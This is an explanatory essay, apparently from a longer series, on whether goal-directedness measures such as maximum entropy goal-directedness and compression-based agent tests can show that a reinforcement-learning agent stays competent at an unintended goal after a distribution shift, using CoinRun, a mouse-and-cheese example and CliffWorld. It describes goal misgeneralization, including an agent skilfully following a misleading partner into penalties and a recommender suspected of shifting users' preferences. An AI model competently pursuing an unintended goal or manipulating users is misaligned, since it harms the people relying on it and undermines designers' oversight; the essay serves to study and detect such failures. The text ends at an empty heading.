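# Can goal-directedness scores show that an agent stays competent at the wrong goal after a distribution shift?

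## What does it mean for an agent to stay competent after a distribution shift?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system, in situations unlike those of its training, still acts with skill but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. To show that a failure is goal misgeneralization, researchers have to show that the agent now does badly at the intended goal and that it is still competent at pursuing another. The first is easy to show by adding up reward, but the second is harder because nobody wrote the other goal down. Goal-directedness scores, which measure how well a supposed goal explains an agent's behaviour, are one possible way to show it.

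### The CoinRun example

The usual illustration is CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to test how well agents trained on some levels of a game can play others. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. In the later version described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the character must get past stationary saws, pacing enemies and deadly chasms. Only the coin brings any reward. In the original game, a level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies, or uses up 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited.

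The game is an environment in the technical sense. At each time step it is in some state (the position of the character, the enemies, the coin), the agent picks an action such as a step or a jump, and the game moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. If the chances of each new state depend only on the present state and action, and not on what happened earlier, the environment together with its rewards forms a Markov decision process. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each situation. A reward function gives each step a number, and the standard measure of a policy π is its expected return:

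V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over the randomness in the game and the policy, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999. At that value, a coin worth 10 points adds about 9.5 to the return if the agent takes it at step 50 and about 6 at step 500, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the coin sooner. A utility function is any rule that gives each outcome a number, and the return is one such rule, applied to a whole run of the game.

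A distribution shift is a change, between training and use, in the situations an agent meets or in how its actions affect them. Testing an agent on levels it has never seen does not by itself create a shift. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, drew their training and test levels from the same distribution. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did introduce a shift in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their training levels, the coin, worth 10 points, is always at the right-hand end next to a wall. In their test levels, it is at a random spot that the character can reach. This changes the situations the agent meets. An example of the other kind of shift would be weakening the character's jump, which changes the effects of its actions.

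An agent that played well in training can now do at least three things. It may go to the coin wherever the coin is. It may run past the coin, clearing saws and enemies as well as before, and carry on to the right-hand end. Or it may no longer play well, and walk into a saw or jump on the spot in front of a crate until time runs out.

The coin-seeking agent earns 10 points, while the agent that runs to the end and the stuck agent both earn 0, so reward doesn't distinguish those two. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) also give 10 points for the coin and 0 for every other outcome, including hitting a monster or running out of time. Averaging over many levels does not help, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it. An agent that always runs right and happens to touch the coin in 30 levels out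 of 100 averages 3 points, and so does an agent that heads for the coin every time but dies on the way in 70. To account for accidental contact, Langosco and colleagues computed how often a policy would hit a coin that was invisible to it, and used that rate as a baseline.

### Two ways of failing

Langosco and colleagues informally define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes this from a capability failure, in which a policy acts incompetently outside its training distribution. In goal misgeneralization, the policy's behaviour there competently advances some high-level goal, but not the intended one. The runner that passes the coin shows goal misgeneralization,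 with "get to the right-hand end" as its alternative goal, while the stuck agent shows a capability failure. Here, "retained competence" refers to the requirement that the agent still act capably after the shift, which separates the two failures.

During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" were rewarded equally. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) defines a level as non-distinguishing when every policy that is best for the alternative goal is also best for the intended one. Training on such levels never pushes an agent away from the alternative goal, but it does teach the agent to jump and dodge, skills that are equally useful for both goals.

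In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a second, stricter informal definition, which also requires the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. By this definition, an agent that runs right skillfully but could not reach a coin on a high ledge has a capability problem. They concede that "capability" is hard to define for a neural network and offer a provisional test, under which a network is capable of a task if a little tuning, much less than learning from scratch would take, makes it do the task well. This test is less clear-cut for CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues suspect that their agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, and if so, it is unclear how much retraining would still count as "a little."

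The distinction matters because the two failures have different worst cases. An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but one that keeps them can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states, as Langosco and colleagues point out. CoinRun can't demonstrate this difference because no outcome there gives a negative reward. Shah and colleagues describe a three-dimensional world with penalties, where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learns in training to follow a partner that knows the order. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that always takes a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Its total fell well below zero, while standing still or moving at random would usually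 have scored 0 or 1.

A reward far below that of random play is therefore a hint that the agent is acting skillfully, but only when the alternative goal conflicts with the intended one. When the agent merely neglects the intended goal, as in CoinRun, its reward looks like that of an agent that does nothing.

Capability failures and goal misgeneralization also need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model should reduce capability failures, but it can make goal misgeneralization worse if the second model is biased, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A developer who mistakes goal misgeneralization for a capability failure may therefore make the agent more dangerous by improving its model of the world.

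### What the definitions leave open

In CoinRun, a human observer can easily tell an agent that runs to the end of the level from one that gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues counted these outcomes, treating death or getting stuck as a capability failure and reaching the end without the coin as goal misgeneralization. This works because they had already guessed the alternative goal of reaching the end. However, they counted deaths and stuck agents only on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, so that count does not measure how much skill agents kept after the shift.

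An observer cannot calculate anything from "acts capably" and "appears to optimize a different reward" if nobody has guessed the agent's alternative goal. Worse, any behaviour is optimal for some reward function. For example, the agent that jumps in front of a crate is perfect at staying in front of the crate. Shah and colleagues try to exclude such cases by requiring a "non-trivial" task at which the agent does nearly as well as possible, but they do not say how to measure triviality, and the distinction between competence and incompetence depends on it.

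Mathematical work can sidestep the difficulty by assumption. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a proof that training can produce an agent that misgeneralizes whenever two goals call for the same best policies throughout training and sharply different ones elsewhere. The proof starts from an agent that is, by stipulation, capable at the alternative goal in every situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise prove that a misgeneralizing policy can exist by exhibiting one that is optimal for the alternative goal after the shift. Someone who has a trained network and a record of its behaviour is in the opposite position, and has to infer the competence that the theorems take as given. (Langosco and colleagues do give a formal definition as well, which compares explanations with and without a goal.)

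### A goal as a means of prediction

Dennett (1971) gives an older, philosophical answer to when something has a goal. In *Intentional Systems*, he asks how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. They could trace the electric currents through the machine (the physical stance) or work through its program (the design stance). Neither is practical with a good chess machine, so the opponent does better to ask which move would be most rational for a player that knows the position and wants to win. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. People take it towards animals without thinking. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know it will go to the cheese.

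*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) turns the idea into a criterion. Anything we can predict reliably and in quantity by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to look for inside it. The observer chooses whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

Dennett saw that, on this view, anything might count as having beliefs and desires. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. He replies that describing the lectern this way doesn't help us predict anything, because we already knew it would stay put and made up its beliefs and desires to fit. Likewise, saying that the CoinRun agent loves one crate fits the level where it got stuck, but doesn't help us predict what it will do in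 the next level, where it may get stuck somewhere else or fall down a chasm. By contrast, if we say that an agent wants to reach the right-hand end, we can predict that it will jump over each new saw and move past each new coin, even in levels that nobody has yet seen it play.

The runner takes different routes through different levels, but the routes share a pattern that is visible only to someone who thinks in terms of what the runner wants. A sceptic may object that a trained network is software, and that anyone with enough computing power can work out its actions from its internals, so goals are at most a convenient shortcut. Robert Nozick similarly suggested to Dennett that Martians who could predict every movement of our bodies from physics would have no use for our beliefs and desires. Dennett answers that the Martians would still miss something real. A stockbroker can place the same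 order through indefinitely many different finger movements, and the Martians would not see what those movements have in common unless they thought about what the broker wants.

Dennett's account needs some care before it can serve as a test of retained competence. He observes that when a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the agent knows or how it weighs its goals, and only then doubt its rationality. That habit is sensible with people, but if we applied it to an agent after a distribution shift, we would classify every capability failure as goal misgeneralization, because we can always try another goal. The test must therefore measure how well a goal predicts the agent's behavior and count poor predictions against it.

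### Log-probability, entropy and nats

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes that step by using a supposed goal to predict an agent's actions and scoring the predictions. The predictions have to be probabilities because a goal seldom determines a single action. A chess player who wants to win, for example, is likely to choose one of a few moves and unlikely to choose any of the others.

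A coin toss illustrates the grading. Before the toss, a forecaster states a probability for each side, and the grade is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the side that comes up. A forecast of 1/2 gets ln(1/2), or about −0.69. A forecast of 1 for the correct side gets 0, the best possible grade. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of separate tosses multiply while their logarithms add. Any particular sequence of ten fair tosses has probability 1/1,024, and forecasting 1/2 each time gives a total grade of ten times −0.69, or about −6.9.

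Now take a bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A forecaster who says "50% heads" still scores −0.69 on every toss. One who says "80% heads" scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 on most tosses and ln 0.2 = −1.61 on the others, and the average is

0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61) ≈ −0.50

A forecaster who says "99% heads" scores well when the coin lands heads but so badly when it lands tails that the average is about −0.93, which is worse than the score for saying 50%. A forecast of 100% heads scores minus infinity the first time the coin lands tails. No forecast has a higher average score than the true probabilities, so the best possible average for this coin is −0.50.

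The coin's entropy is 0.50, the same number without its minus sign. Entropy measures how unpredictable the coin is even to someone who knows its exact probabilities. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero.

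A policy also has an entropy, which is the entropy of the agent's choice in each situation, averaged over the situations it meets and summed over the steps if there are several. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right, and moves one way or the other. If it always goes to the cheese, its policy has zero entropy. An onlooker who knows only that the mouse goes left half the time can score at best −0.69 nats per move when predicting it, while one who supposes that it wants the cheese can score 0. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, its choices are as predictable as the bent coin's tosses, and the onlooker who supposes that it wants the cheese can score −0.50.

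A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, behaves with zero entropy, yet the hypothesis that it wants cheese predicts its moves no better than a blind guess. So predictability alone is not evidence that an agent is pursuing a given goal. Assuming that the agent has the goal must also improve predictions of what it does. Even this test has a limit, because a supposed wish to be on the left would predict the mouse's moves perfectly. The scores alone give no more reason to reject that wish than to reject a lectern's supposed wish to stay where it is.

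## How does maximum entropy goal-directedness score a policy?

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better an observer predicts a policy by assuming that the agent pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. If the observer predicted that the agent always takes a best action, as a perfect agent would, the prediction would score minus infinity at the agent's first mistake. Trained agents make mistakes, so MEG lets the observer assume any level of skill.

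### From a goal to a forecast

The observer first picks out something the system does, treats it as a decision, and writes down a utility function over the decision's possible outcomes. In the mouse and cheese example, the three variables are the side where the cheese lies, the direction the mouse moves, and whether it gets the cheese. The observer supposes that the mouse chooses its direction to get the cheese, and assigns +1 to getting it and −1 to missing it. As in Dennett's account, nothing inside the mouse has to correspond to these numbers.

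The observer next considers each level of skill, meaning each average utility that some policy can reach. For the mouse, these range from −1 to +1. Many policies may reach the same average. A mouse averages 0.6 if it goes to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides, but also if it always goes when the cheese is on the left and only 60% of the time when it is on the right. The observer picks the policy with the highest entropy at each average, which here is 80% on both sides. This gives a family of forecasts, from a mouse that always avoids the cheese, through one that moves at random, to one that always finds it.

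The observer then picks the forecast in the family that best predicts the actual policy, grades it by its average log-probability, and subtracts the grade of a blind guess. In symbols, the MEG of a policy π for a utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σₜ ( ln π′(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k) ) ]

Π_U is the family of forecasts, aₜ is the agent's action at step t, sₜ is the information it has at that step, and k is the number of actions it can choose from. E_π is the average over runs of the actual policy, and the sum is over the steps of each run.

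Maximum entropy goal-directedness uses the most random policy at each level of skill because any other choice would assume something that neither the goal nor the level of skill implies. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, also proved that this choice has the best worst-case predictive score. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the mouse averages 0.6. Forecasting 80% success on both sides scores −0.50 nats however the mouse divides its successes. Forecasting 90% on the left and 70% on the right scores −0.40 if the mouse never errs on the left and errs 40% of the time on the right. If those error rates are swapped, the same forecast scores −0.67, which is hardly better than forecasting 50% on both sides.

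### The mouse's score

For a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form:

P(action) = e^(β × utility of the action) / (sum of the same expression over all actions)

MacDermott and colleagues call a policy of this kind soft-optimal. It takes better actions more often, and the rationality parameter β sets how much more often. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β approaches infinity the policy takes only the best actions.

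For the mouse, the forecast probability of going to the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). With β = ln 2, about 0.69, this becomes 2 / (2 + ½), or 0.8. That is the best forecast for a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and the difference between its grade of −0.50 and the −0.69 of a blind guess gives a MEG of 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is best predicted by an infinite β, and its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. The same calculation for other mice gives these values:

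| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average utility | Best β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than purely random. Over 20 independent trials, the 80% mouse's score adds up to about 3.9 nats, so a typical record of its moves is about 47 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random movement. For the perfect mouse, the ratio is about a million.

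In the top rows of the table, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because a negative β makes the forecast prefer worse actions. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because, they argue, such consistent failure is no accident. They also mention a signed version, which gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than random. The sign is worth keeping when studying goal misgeneralization. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the agent that followed a bad partner through the coloured spheres collected far less reward than random play would have, so its unsigned MEG for the intended goal would be above zero. Someone could wrongly conclude from that score that the agent was pursuing what its designers wanted.

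An observer who has recorded runs of the agent but doesn't have its policy can estimate MEG by averaging over the runs. This estimate is consistent, but it is unbiased only for a forecast that the observer fixed in advance, although MacDermott and colleagues describe it as unbiased. When the observer fits β to the same runs, the estimate tends to be too high. For example, a mouse that moves at random has a true MEG of 0, but after a single trial the best β is positive or negative infinity and the estimate is 0.69. The error shrinks as runs accumulate, but it matters when there are only a few recordings of an agent after a shift.

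### Inverse reinforcement learning

The idea of using the most random policy as a forecast comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes an expert and infers a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is useful for tasks such as driving, which people can easily demonstrate but would struggle to write a reward function for. But many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. Some differ only in scale, which is harmless, but others would lead to different behaviour in situations the expert never met.

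The standard method starts with a list of features, measurable quantities such as a car's speed or its distance from the edge of the lane, and assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Any policy with the same average for every feature as the expert then earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Many policies meet this condition, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy. That policy has the soft-optimal form, with one weight for each feature, and these weights serve as the inferred reward function. To find them, the algorithm guesses the weights, computes the soft-optimal policy for that guess, and compares the policy's feature averages with the expert's. If the expert's average for a feature is higher, the algorithm raises that feature's weight and tries again.

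Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on imperfect behaviour. They took a controller that kept a simulated helicopter hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. An older method tried to find a cost function that would make such flights optimal. The resulting controller flew badly, because no optimal flight under any cost function had the features of the noisy ones. The maximum entropy method does not need optimal demonstrations. Its policy matches their average performance by design, and in the experiment the best controller for the learned cost function did better than the demonstrated flights.

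The score uses causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable each action is given only the information the agent had when it acted. Measuring the entropy of whole runs instead would include the environment's own randomness. Gleave and Toyer show why this is a problem with an example where an agent can take a long, safe path to a goal or a shortcut that may end badly. A model that maximizes the entropy of whole runs is biased towards the shortcut simply because its outcome is uncertain. If an observer used such a model to score a careful agent, the forecasts would be worse because of a bias towards risk that was not meant to be part of the goal.

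The principle is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for example, applies it to games with very large numbers of players, on the grounds that it picks the least biased explanation of the data.

MEG measures how far a given goal explains what an agent does, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers which goal the agent has. MacDermott and colleagues therefore had to change the inverse reinforcement learning method. They replaced its separate condition for each feature with a single condition on average utility, which they repeat for every level of average utility that a policy can reach. As a result, the utility function doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features.

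### Why the units of utility don't matter

A utility function has no natural units. An agent that values cheese at +1 and its absence at −1 makes the same choices as one that values them at +2 and −2, but the second pair of numbers produces a sharper forecast when put straight into the formula of inverse reinforcement learning, which has no separate β. Researchers often use that formula with complicated reward functions, but the grade the forecast receives then depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

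MacDermott and colleagues work this out for the mouse that always goes to the cheese. The forecast's grade is −0.13 nats with the original utilities and −0.018 with the doubled ones, so the mouse seems to want the cheese more when the observer assigns larger utilities. For the 80% mouse, doubling the utilities lowers the grade. The original utilities give a forecast of 88% and a grade of −0.53, while the doubled ones give a forecast of 98% and a grade of −0.82, which is worse than a blind guess. The grade therefore depends both on whether the mouse is after the cheese and on whether the observer happened to choose units that match its error rate.

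MEG avoids this by searching over all levels of skill. If the observer doubles every utility, the best β halves, and the forecast and the score stay the same. The score also stays the same if the observer multiplies the utilities by any other nonzero number or adds a constant to them. The multiplier can be negative, which turns a preference for cheese into an aversion to it, so the unsigned score treats seeking and avoiding cheese alike.

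### Agents that act more than once

In most environments an action matters mainly for what it makes possible later. The usual way to find the best policy is value iteration, which works backwards from the end. The value of a final action is the utility it brings. The value of any earlier action is its immediate utility plus the value of the best action that can follow it, averaged over the environment's randomness.

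A forecast for an imperfect agent cannot assume that the best action will follow. Soft value iteration therefore replaces the value of the best next action with a "soft" maximum over all of them:

Q(s, a) = E[ u + (1/β) ln Σ e^(β Q(s′, a′)) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, u is the immediate utility, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The forecast probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ). MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, each attainable average utility has exactly one most random policy, and that this policy has this form.

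A small example shows how the soft maximum behaves. Say an agent first enters room A or room B and then takes one of two exits. In room A, one exit is worth +1 and the other −1. In room B, both are worth +1. Ordinary value iteration gives both rooms a value of 1, as an agent that never errs can get +1 in either. With β = ln 2, the soft value of room A is 1.32 and that of room B is 2, so the forecast is that the agent will enter room B about 62% of the time. Part of the preference comes from the risk of taking the wrong exit in room A. The rest comes from randomness itself, because room B offers two equally good ways to finish and a highly random policy will use both. (The soft value of room A exceeds 1 for the same reason, since it includes a bonus for entropy.)

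It remains to find the best β. MacDermott and colleagues show that the grade changes with β at a rate equal to

(average utility of the actual policy) − (average utility of the forecast)

If the agent's average utility is higher than the forecast's, the observer has assumed too little skill and should raise β. If it is lower, the observer should lower β. The algorithm for a known utility function starts with some β, runs soft value iteration, compares the two averages, adjusts β in proportion to the difference, and repeats. For the 80% mouse, the actual average is 0.6. Starting from β = 0, where the forecast averages 0, and adding the whole difference each time, the algorithm moves to 0.60, then 0.66, then 0.68, and settles at ln 2. Because the grade is a concave function of β, the algorithm can't get stuck at a local maximum that falls short of the best grade. For a perfect policy the best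 β may be infinite, in which case the algorithm never reaches it, but the score still converges.

Under this rule, every policy has a grade of zero relative to chance at β = 0, and at other values of β the actual policy affects the calculation only through its average utility. This matters for retained competence because two policies that earn the same average utility in the same environment have the same MEG for that utility function, however differently they behave. The mouse that never errs on the left but often errs on the right scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that errs equally on both sides. Among policies that do better than chance, a higher return always means a higher MEG.

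Once someone has guessed the alternative goal, MEG ranks agents in the same order as their total return on it. If one CoinRun agent reaches the right-hand end more often than another, it has the higher MEG for reaching the end, provided that both do better than chance. MEG adds a scale, because a MEG of zero always means that the agent's behaviour is no better evidence of the goal than random play would be, whereas a return of 3 points means little unless we know what random play would score and how hard it is to do better.

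### The range of possible scores

MEG is never negative in its unsigned form, because random action is always one of the forecasts. The highest possible score is the sum of ln k over all decisions, where k is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches it when it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. If several actions are equally good, even a perfect agent scores below the maximum. For example, if a mouse is at a junction with four exits, two of which lead to cheese, the best forecast for a perfect mouse with no other habits is an even split between those two. The mouse scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69, while the maximum for four options is ln 4 = 1.39.

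Under these limits, Dennett's lectern scores at most ln 1, which is zero, if an observer models it as having only one possible action. But if the observer models it as always choosing to stay still rather than move left or right, it has three options and gets the maximum score for the goal of staying still.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that an agent scores zero for any goal that depends only on things it cannot affect. Suppose a mouse runs left whenever a lamp is on and right whenever it is off. The mouse scores zero for caring about the lamp, even though its moves can be predicted perfectly from the lamp, because nothing it does changes the lamp. Every policy earns the same average utility, and the most random policy with that average is to move at random. That policy predicts the mouse's moves no better than a blind guess. A correlation between what an agent does and some feature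 of its surroundings is therefore not enough for a positive score.

### Searching for an unknown goal

If nobody has guessed the alternative goal, the observer can choose a class of utility functions and take the highest MEG that any of them achieves. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but has no clear idea how. Often the observer chooses some target variables and considers every utility function over them.

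When the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are in effect three such functions, since units don't matter: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. If the observer adds the mouse's final position to the targets, the class also includes functions in which the mouse wants to be on the left, and the score of a mouse that always runs left rises from zero to 0.69. The choice of targets can also hide a real goal. For example, an agent that follows instructions may bring about quite different outcomes on different occasions, and its goal-directedness shows fully only if the targets include the instruction.

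Another of their theorems concerns goals that lie far in the future. A second mouse, in a longer grid, smells which way the cheese lies, moves, smells again, and moves again. Its moves affect its reward only through the state they leave it in. Then the score for that intermediate state is at least as high as the score for the final outcome. The proof constructs a utility function that values each intermediate state by the outcomes it tends to lead to. Every policy earns the same average utility under this function as under the original one, so the two produce the same forecasts. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal before the final outcome, but the score alone may not distinguish an agent that wants the outcome from one that wants the step before it.

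For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its parameters along with β. The update rule resembles the one for feature weights in inverse reinforcement learning. Roughly, if the agent spends more time in some states than forecast, the algorithm changes the network to give those states higher utility, then recomputes the forecast and compares again.

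The grade is concave in β but not in the parameters of a neural network, so the search may end at a utility function that is better than its neighbours but worse than one further away. That function is still a member of the class, so the score the search returns is a lower bound on the highest score in the class.

### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, an environment from seals, a toolkit for testing algorithms that learn what to do from user-supplied data. CliffWorld is a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them along the top row are a cliff. A wind blows towards the cliff, and with probability 0.3 the agent ends up one square higher than it intended. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else, so an agent that walks close to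 the cliff saves time but risks being blown onto it.

For an optimal policy in this environment, the known-utility algorithm gave a MEG of 37.8 nats for the true reward function. The experimenters then used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to search for a utility function over states. Because the result depends on the network's random starting point, they ran the search several times and reported a mean of 34.3 nats, with a spread of ±2.6.

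The second number ought to be at least as high as the first. The true reward depends only on which square the agent is in, and a network of that size should be able to assign almost any values to 40 squares. So the search could have found a utility function that scores about 37.8, but it fell short by 3.5 nats on average. These figures are for the version with a single goal square. With larger goal regions, the search found narrower goals that scored higher than the true reward. Each search gives a valid lower bound, so the best of several would be a tighter bound than their mean.

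The gap is under a tenth of the score, but the environment is very small, and the gap for a network that plays from images is unknown. If an agent keeps its skills after a shift but the search fails to find its alternative goal, the low score will look like a capability failure. A developer could roughly gauge this risk as the CliffWorld experiment did, by training an agent on a known goal in the same environment and checking how much of its known-utility score the search recovers. Apart from estimation errors, a high score does not have this problem, because stopping the search too early can only make the score too low.

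### What the observer needs

To compute MEG, an observer must be able to run different policies in the environment and measure their effects on the target variables, though the algorithms don't need an explicit causal diagram. The policies include nearly random ones, since the search over β passes through low levels of skill. Recordings of the agent are not enough, because predicting what a cheese-seeking mouse would do requires knowing what would happen if it went the other way, and a record of a mouse that always goes right doesn't contain that information.

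This is easy to arrange in a game. It is much harder for the recommender system, where running the forecasts would mean either showing real people content chosen by nearly random policies or building a simulation of the users good enough to trust.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Exact soft value iteration assigns a value to every action in every state, which is easy for the 40 squares of CliffWorld but infeasible for the practically unlimited levels of CoinRun. In CoinRun, the observer would have to estimate the soft values and average utilities from samples, which would give only an approximate lower bound. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, describe them as preliminary, and warn that the computation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings.

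## How do compression accounts decide whether a goal explains behaviour?

On compression accounts, a goal explains a system's behaviour only if naming the goal describes the behaviour more briefly than stating what the system does in each situation. MEG compares a goal only with random action, so a mouse that always runs left gets the top score for wanting to be on the left, even though an observer could predict the same runs from the rule "go left", which mentions no goal.

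### Probability as code length

Suppose someone wants to send a record of an agent's moves in as few bits as possible. A good code uses short strings for likely moves and long strings for unlikely ones. If a forecast gives a move probability p, the best code for that forecast spends −log₂ p bits on it, or −ln p nats. This is the forecaster's grade from the coin example with the sign reversed, so a better forecast is the same thing as a shorter code. (Real codes use whole bits, but over a long record the rounding costs almost nothing.)

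The receiver also has to know which hypothesis the sender used to forecast the moves, so the full message describes the hypothesis and then gives the moves, encoded using its forecast. Describing a hypothesis in ℓ bits is equivalent to giving it a prior probability of 2^−ℓ, so the hypothesis with the shortest total message is the most probable one under Bayes' rule.

There are two ways to describe an agent's behaviour. A direct rule lists an action for every situation, which takes 48 bits for 24 situations and four actions. The other description names a goal and lets the receiver work out the actions with a planner, a program that finds the best actions for any given goal. Naming one of four goals takes 2 bits. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that most action lists cannot be shortened, whereas a policy from reinforcement learning can always be written as a training algorithm plus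 a reward function.

The essay adds that any policy can be written in this second form if the reward function is contrived enough, for example by rewarding the agent for following the list. But that reward function contains the list, so it takes just as many bits to describe. For the agent that got stuck, "it wants to stay in front of this crate" is no shorter than "it stays in front of this crate". Counting the length of the goal therefore answers the objection that any behaviour is optimal for some reward function.

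*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a probability. It calls a system a device if an observer describes it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it optimizes. A falling stone is better described as a device, since a wish to reach the ground would not explain its parabolic path. A thermostat is borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is better described as an agent. It plays at a high level even without searching ahead, and its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system can therefore count as an agent even if it only reacts to the current position.

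### Scoring the goal hypothesis

For each possible goal, Orseau and colleagues assume an ε-greedy agent, which takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε. (In the usual definition, the random steps can also land on a best action. They changed this to simplify the mathematics.) The observer doesn't know ε, so they average the probability of the recorded actions over all values of ε from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. The integral has an exact solution. If one of k actions is best at every step, and the agent makes m mistakes in T steps, the result is

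P(actions | goal) = 1 / [ (k − 1)^m × (T + 1) × C(T, m) ]

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the T steps are mistakes.

The following example applies the formula to numbers that are not in the paper. An agent has four actions, one of them best at each step, and takes the best one in 18 of 20 steps. The probability is 1/(9 × 21 × 190), or 1 in 35,910, and the code length is the logarithm of that number, 10.5 nats. Each factor corresponds to a part of the message:

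| What the sender has to state | Possibilities | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| How many mistakes there were, from 0 to 20 | 21 | 3.04 |
| Which two steps they were | 190 | 5.25 |
| Which of three wrong actions the agent took each time | 9 | 2.20 |

The receiver can work out the 18 correct actions from the goal. If the sender assumes random action instead, each step takes ln 4 nats to encode, for a total of 27.7 nats. Using the goal shortens the message by 17.2 nats, so the record is about 31 million times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under random action.

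If the observer had known in advance that ε was 0.1, the code would have taken 8.7 nats. The other 1.8 nats are needed because the observer doesn't know how often the agent errs. MEG doesn't include this extra length, so its estimates are too high when there are few recordings. But under the formula above, one correct move out of two possible ones has probability 1/2, the same as under random action, so a single trial is no evidence of a goal.

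However, averaging over all values of ε also favours a goal-based description of an agent that avoids its goal. If an agent never takes the best action in 20 steps, its behaviour takes 25.0 nats to encode, which is also fewer than under the random-action model. Values of ε above 3/4 describe this kind of avoidance, just as a negative β does in MEG. An observer who wants to exclude it has to restrict the range of ε.

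In the last step, Orseau and colleagues combine the goals by giving each a prior weight and adding up the weighted probabilities. They call this sum the agent mixture. With four equally weighted goals, of which only one fits the record, the description length rises by ln 4, from 10.5 to 11.9 nats. With 31 million equally weighted goals, the increase would cancel the advantage over random action.

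### Scoring the device hypothesis

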